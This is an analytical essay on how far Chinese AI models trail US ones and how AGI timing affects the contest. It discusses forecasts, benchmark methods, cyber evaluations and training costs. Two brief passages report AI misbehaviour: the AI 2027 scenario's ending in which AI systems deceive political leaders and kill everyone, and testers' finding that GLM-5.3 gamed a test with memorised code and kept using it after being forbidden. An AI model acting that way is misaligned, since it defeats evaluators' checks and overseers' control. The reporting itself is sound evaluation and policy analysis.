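# The US–China AI gap if AGI arrives in the early 2030s rather than 2027

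## Why the date of AGI matters to the US–China contest

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2022 the United States has tried to stay ahead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Much of the strategic writing of 2024 and 2025 assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive around 2027, with the United States ahead and China short of chips. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though forecasters define it differently, which can shift their predicted dates by years. Which conclusions about the contest depend on AGI arriving around 2027, and which would still hold if it arrived in the early 2030s?

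A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Short timelines point to about 2027 or 2028, and longer ones to the early 2030s. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train and run them on compute, or computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Some developers, especially Chinese ones, release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model. China's lag is the number of months between the best US model reaching some measured capability and a Chinese model reaching it. A lead is the same gap described from the side of the country or company that is ahead. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

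### Three beliefs and a chip advantage

American worry about Chinese AI predates the worry about AGI. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and US defence circles took notice at once. The Biden administration imposed its first sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The argument for the controls changed afterwards. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the industry, three ideas then became popular together in US policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would hold lasting dominance. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of an alliance of democracies that would scale up quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner,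 a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the survival of the free world was at stake.

Together, the three beliefs made a temporary advantage look decisive. Chip restrictions weaken over time because the target country stockpiles chips, smuggles them and builds its own industry. But if AGI is near, the restrictions only have to last until it arrives. The October 2022 controls would have to hold for about five years if AGI arrives in 2027, and about ten if it arrives in 2032.

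A fast takeoff widens whatever lead exists when AGI arrives. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, offers a way to quantify this. It uses a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic research that a company completes in one week with AI's help. If the leading company has a multiplier of 10 and a rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader is by then five years of ordinary research ahead. If the leader can use those six months to secure its position permanently, the rival's later arrival makes no difference.

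The scenario itself describes a limit to this stretching. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to under four days, but only for perhaps five to ten halvings, after which returns diminish and the leader hits a plateau. A rival who reaches the same plateau half a year later has lost only if the leader did something irreversible in the meantime. The argument therefore depends most on the belief that the leader's advantage would last, which is also the hardest belief to test.

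Changing the date of AGI directly affects the first belief but not the other two. A fast takeoff in 2032 would extend a lead as much as one in 2027, but it is uncertain whether there would still be a lead by then.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive have already affected Washington's debate over chip policy toward China. Several of President Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". According to Transformer, the case for cutting off China's chip supply begins to weaken once AGI is no longer the goal. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, preferred to define victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips.

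Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that it is not, because most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent, the leadership has not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a Manhattan-style project. Transformer makes much the same case, noting that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that its latest Five-Year Plan speaks only of exploring "development paths" towards it. The two sources are not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article. Their evidence is also mostly about what the Chinese state has announced. It is a good reason to doubt that Beijing was trying to reach AGI by 2027, but a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do by 2032, after several more years of watching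 the technology improve.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* turned the three beliefs into a story with dates. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds ever larger datacentres and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership "wakes up". It begins merging the country's AI research into one collective, sends new chips to a giant datacentre beside a nuclear plant, and considers stealing OpenBrain's model and blockading Taiwan. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leader slows down. In the race ending, as Antena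 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* summarises it, the AI systems deceive political leaders and kill everyone by the mid-2030s.

The scenario was widely read, and Vice President Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as their forecast.

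### How the forecasts moved

AGI timelines lengthened during 2025. Early that year Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress. A common measure of progress is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach eight hours by the summer, but they fell well short. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged this somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said around the turn of the year that many people had pushed their dates back as they saw how uneven AI performance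 was.

In December 2025 the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the stages before full automation. Newspapers reported that doomsday had been postponed to the 2030s. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in the coverage. The shift of three to five years was between the two models' outputs, and the modellers' own opinions moved less. Eli Lifland's median for a similar coding milestone, for example, was already 2030 when the old model's output was December 2028.

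The political reaction began before the new model came out. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported Krishnan's annoyance in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that national policy had been based on an idea without sound analysis behind it, and that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term.

Five months later the same forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizon, and both men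 cut their estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years to one.

The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it to arrive later than an automated coder. So in April, even after shortening his timeline, Lifland still placed AGI after mid-2030.

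In August the AI Futures Project added a second way to date the coding milestone. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, where 1 means no help. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring, though the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three. Brendan Halstead, the third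 author, was less certain than the model's results would suggest. He gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives in the 2030s or later.

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI progress was running at very roughly twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. This surprised people who follow AI professionally. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt, who had been too optimistic about the speed of progress at the start of 2025, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in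 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* storyline. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The METR report is hard to assess because it measures scores on well-specified tests and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI and Google figures on how staff actually use AI, and finds that the tasks AI completes reliably there are far shorter than benchmark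 trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of internal tasks that AI could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. However, Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings could be true.

Opinion outside the AI Futures group is also divided. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, moved his AGI estimate from "five to ten years" in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In May 2026 he had suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner. Marcus wrote in November 2025, before any of the 2026 evidence was available, that AGI would probably not arrive this decade.

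AGI in the early 2030s is therefore plausible but well short of a consensus forecast, and the latest evidence from inside a leading company points to an earlier date. The AI Futures forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments could also push AGI into the 2030s, even if the forecast is right about the technology. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback, and this seems right for China policy too.

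### What five more years could change

The timing could affect how far China lags behind the US when AGI arrives. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the lag at about seven months. If AGI came in 2027, the lag would probably be close to what it is now. By 2032 Chinese developers would have had time for many more generations of models, and the lag could have disappeared or grown much larger.

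China's chip supply grows more slowly than its models improve, because factories and lithography machines take years to build. Over one year, China is limited to roughly the chips it can already make, buy or smuggle, but over six years its supply also depends on new factories and changes to US export controls.

The expected date also affects governments' incentives. A government that expects AGI within a year or two, and whose rival is clearly behind, has a reason to race and to treat the sacrifices as temporary. If AGI is six years away and the rival is close, racing requires more sacrifice and is less certain to succeed, though fear of being overtaken could just as well drive the government to race.

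A later date would also give diplomacy more time. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so AGI in the early 2030s would arrive under a successor, who could inherit working arrangements with Beijing or abandon them. The two governments would have years to test ways of checking on each other's datacentres before the stakes were highest. If AGI arrived in 2027, they would have to rely largely on existing channels.

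## How far Chinese models trail, and how the lag is measured

The AI Futures Project's estimate of about seven months is one of many. Some analysts compare test scores and give the gap as a percentage, some give the best Chinese model's rank on a leaderboard, and others estimate the lag in months. In 2026, these three measures moved in opposite directions within a few weeks.

### Percentages, ranks and months

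On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the top Chinese models 3% behind their US rivals, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks scored out of 100. V4.1 Flash, released in September by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The gap looks larger when the same scores are compared by points lost, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a difference of 14%.

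A percentage gap also shrinks as models approach the top of a test, even if China isn't catching up. Suppose both countries improve at the same steady speed, so the lag in months never changes, and a Chinese model always has one tenth of the US leader's odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When the US model solves 50% of the test, its odds are 1 to 1, so the Chinese model's are 1 to 10 and it solves 9%. When the US model reaches 99%, the Chinese model reaches 91%, and when the US model reaches 99.9%, the Chinese model reaches 99%. The gap falls from 41 points to 8 and then to 1. At 83 out of 100, LiveBench scores still have some room to rise, so the fall in the gap from 15% to 3% probably includes real catching up, but the percentages alone don't show how much.

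Some scales do not suit percentages. In April 2026 Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a US–China gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. Alibaba's rating is 3.6% below Anthropic's, but Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no true zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 2.2% without changing the expected result of any match-up. A 54-point lead means that voters should prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

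A different problem with ranks is that they count the models ahead of a given model without measuring how far ahead they are. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it entered the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models, and each one that scored higher pushed it down a place, however small the lead.

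To measure the lag in months, many analysts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and counting from a few months earlier gives about 15. At 15 points a year, a model 5 points behind is four months behind.

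Epoch AI compares the two countries by another method. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day on which the best US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By this count, the lag since 2023 has averaged seven months, with a low of four months and a peak of 14 in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data stop in December 2025, when the best Chinese model scored 145.3 and the best US model 154.0. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months. Dividing the 8.7-point gap by 14 points a year gives seven and a half months, so the two methods roughly agreed at that date.

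The agreement did not last. A later analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models, which is nearly the same comparison, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed. Since January 2026 the best open models have been behind by an average of 8 points and four months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months. The likely reason for the mismatch is that US models improve in jumps. On the day a US company releases a model 10 points better than its predecessor, a Chinese model that had matched the old one falls 10 points behind, while its lag in months starts from zero. So between late 2025 and 2026 the lag in months roughly halved while the gap in points barely moved. (Epoch revises its scores from time to time, so this comparison is rough.)

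The same gap can therefore look large or small, depending on whether it is measured in benchmark scores or in months. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher on the Artificial Analysis index than GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Yet a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out only about four months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

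### The US government's estimates

The most detailed public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the US frontier, because it performed like the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months, because V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests DeepSeek chose.

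CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It lets examiners estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without knowing either in advance. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model *i* with ability θᵢ solves a task *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving any given task, and 200 more points mean about three times.

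DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 39% of the time. To find the lag, CAISI plots the scores of each country's best models by release date and measures how much earlier US models reached the same score. Tasks easy enough for every strong model to solve hardly affect the estimated differences between those models.

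The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but DeepSeek's results were very uneven. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The overall lag therefore depends on how much weight each kind of test gets, and CAISI weighted five domains equally.

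PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also the only two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI neither took from public sources nor published itself, so outsiders cannot check the questions or rerun the tests. These two contribute much of the gap. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning and PortBench was one of two in software engineering, so on the nine benchmarks alone CAISI's weighting would give the pair 30% of the total. CAISI is also not a disinterested party, since it belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released with CAISI's first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

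On balance, the private tests seem more of a strength than a weakness, because a developer can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions it has never seen. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before it had the results. The gap was still wide on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has since described as public. GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 32%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from only part of the set. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who has no stake in American prestige, found the same pattern, calculating that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times described his work, which predates GLM-5.2.

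CAISI's next full assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), was more favorable to China. It does not state a lag in months, but CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, so the lag is about six months. For cyber capabilities, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag is four months.

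CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six in a single spring. Some of that improvement may be real, but CAISI had also changed its tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest results, and added a test of hacking ability. Without ARC-AGI-2, the second study had no test of abstract reasoning. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On PortBench, the only private test used in both studies, there was no improvement. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had not been released to the public, scored 80%.

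### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Government testers pay particular attention to hacking, partly because it is dangerous and partly because success is easy to verify. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. The institute therefore estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

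Kimi K3 arrived a month after GLM-5.2 with much stronger publicity. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model at the time. Within hours it topped Arena's coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had done before, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

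A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best US models did so in six or seven.

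These results are hard to convert into a lag in months. The testers could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Still, the results differ greatly from Moonshot's own benchmark results. Claude Opus 4.8, which Kimi K3 beat on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, scored 38% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it earlier that month. A model can be near the top in everyday coding but well behind in a harder skill that its developer did not advertise.

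Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August, and testers disagreed about how far behind it was. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic likened it to Mythos Preview, which the company had announced about five months earlier. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported their ExploitBench results as 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that this open one was dangerous, so it had some reason to stress the similarity. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index built from several cyber tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

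The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which would allow a lag of up to eight months. Estimates of the lag for this one model in one field therefore range from about five to eight months.

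### What the public comparisons leave out

US companies do not release all their models to the public. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek compares publicly released models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepted a case for a lag of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release and ignoring Mythos-class models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders know little about them. If US companies hold back more, or for longer, the true lag is larger than published. Unreleased models matter most in the race to AGI, because a company's researchers can use them to speed up their own work long before customers get access.

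Training towards the tests also inflates a model's scores. Ihle thought that Chinese developers might be doing this unintentionally, and Mowshowitz treats an open model's benchmark results as a ceiling on its practical ability. Irregular found a related problem when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem inflates the measured progress of both countries. It distorts the measured gap only if one side's models rely on memorised code more.

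Some testing errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. A model's score depends on the instructions, software tools and computing budget that testers give it, and testers may know less about getting the best from an unfamiliar open model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a special prompt from Z.ai. To guard against such mistakes, CAISI checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results, but only on exam-style questions. It used a generic set-up for its agent tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools. If Chinese models need more tailoring than American ones, that set-up could explain part of the wide gap on PortBench.

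Foreign governments scrutinize closed Chinese models less than open ones. CAISI prefers to download a model and run it on its own servers, which it cannot do with a closed one. A closed model could in principle be well ahead of the open ones that foreign testers examine. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was available only through the company's own service, scored 145.28 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as the 145.26 scored by Alibaba's best open model. That is reassuring about one company at one date, but Chinese developers could stop publishing their best work, which would make the public figures a much weaker measure of China as a whole.

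### Whether the gap is narrowing

Assessments from autumn 2026 conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence reported its record low of 3% in October. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That is a 38% lead, up from 17% in June. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added, so the index exaggerates how much the gap widened. Tom's Hardware also guessed that the lag could grow to nine months, treating Epoch's cyber estimate for GLM-5.3 as a general one and assuming that newer US models and tighter restrictions would add to it.

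It is hard to track the gap over time without changing the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so using one fixed set gives a false picture of how the gap changes. Newer models all score near the top on an old test, while a new test may be too hard to separate older models. This problem affects estimates in months less than percentages. A late-2026 estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

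| Models compared | Source | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models of January–September 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Best Chinese model, December 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
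| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Best Chinese models, late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | General | about 6.5 |

The lag shrank most between May 2024, when it was 14 months, and 2025, when it was less than ten. It probably shrank again, by a smaller amount, in the first half of 2026, when GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier than earlier Chinese models had. UK AISI's series is the best evidence for this second change, because one institute tested both generations of open models in the same field. Since June there has been no good sign that the lag in months has shrunk further, and the later cyber estimate is at the upper end of the earlier range. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, and anything from four to eight is defensible.

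Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that commentators keep describing the gap as closing even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to evidence. Release timing is another explanation. Each strong Chinese release narrows the gap with the US models of that week, and the next American release widens it again, so a newspaper that covers only the Chinese launches will report a narrowing every time.

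These figures don't support extrapolating to a date in the early 2030s when China catches up. The recent improvement of about two months is no larger than the disagreement between testers looking at the same model. A steady lag in months also would not mean a steady gap in capability. If progress at the leading US companies has doubled in speed, as METR's researchers found at Anthropic, a developer six months behind now has as much ground to make up as one that was a year behind before the acceleration.

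## How Chinese developers catch up

A company at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones, because it can't know which ideas will work. A company six months behind can skip many of the failures because it knows that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. Chinese developers get this knowledge from published research, open-weight models, American models' answers, researchers who change employers and sometimes theft. They also benefit as training costs fall across the industry.

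### Published methods and open weights

Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. The leading US companies publish much less today, but competitors can still learn from their product launches. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones, but did not publish the details. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with a paper explaining how to train one.

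An open-weight model saves a developer who is behind more work than a research paper does, because the developer can start from the trained model and skip the most expensive stage of training. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official open releases with versions that outside developers had trained further. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as models grew, so developers can't reach the frontier just by modifying released models.

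Alibaba released more than 100 open models from a single family in 2024, and any Chinese competitor could build on them immediately. The US government can do little to stop this sharing, but Chinese companies could end it themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for a larger American lead, claims that some of them are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

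DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research. It released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, made by training V3 further to reason, on 20 January 2025. Both were open-weight. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the October 2022 controls. The H800 calculated about as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the time but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The US government stopped its sale to China in October 2023. V3 is therefore much stronger evidence of what a Chinese developer could do with chips sold under the earlier, looser controls than of what it could do without them.

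DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Training it to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek said the figure excluded its earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again counting only chip time.

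Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are hundreds of times higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent or committed about $1.6 billion on servers. This outside estimate could be far off, but both figures could be right, because the lower one covers two months' rent on a small part of the fleet, while the higher one is the cost of owning all of it.

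Investors reacted to the smaller number, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The same article gives the usual comparison, a training cost of more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 was 21 months older than V3, and if training costs fall fivefold each year, a $100 million model costs about $6 million after 21 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly on the existing trend, which he put at about a fourfold fall in cost each year, and that what was new was that a Chinese company got there first.

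Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, used all 405 billion parameters for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many. V3 still scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

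### How fast a known capability gets cheaper

Researchers disagree widely about how fast such savings generally come. A 2024 study from Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. In late 2025 Epoch used its capabilities index to make a new estimate and got a higher rate, which it judged broadly consistent with the first. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. His estimates ranged from 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how he averaged the same data.

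Small differences in these rates matter a great deal to a follower with less compute:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall after six months | Time until one tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 4-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7.7-fold | 7 months |

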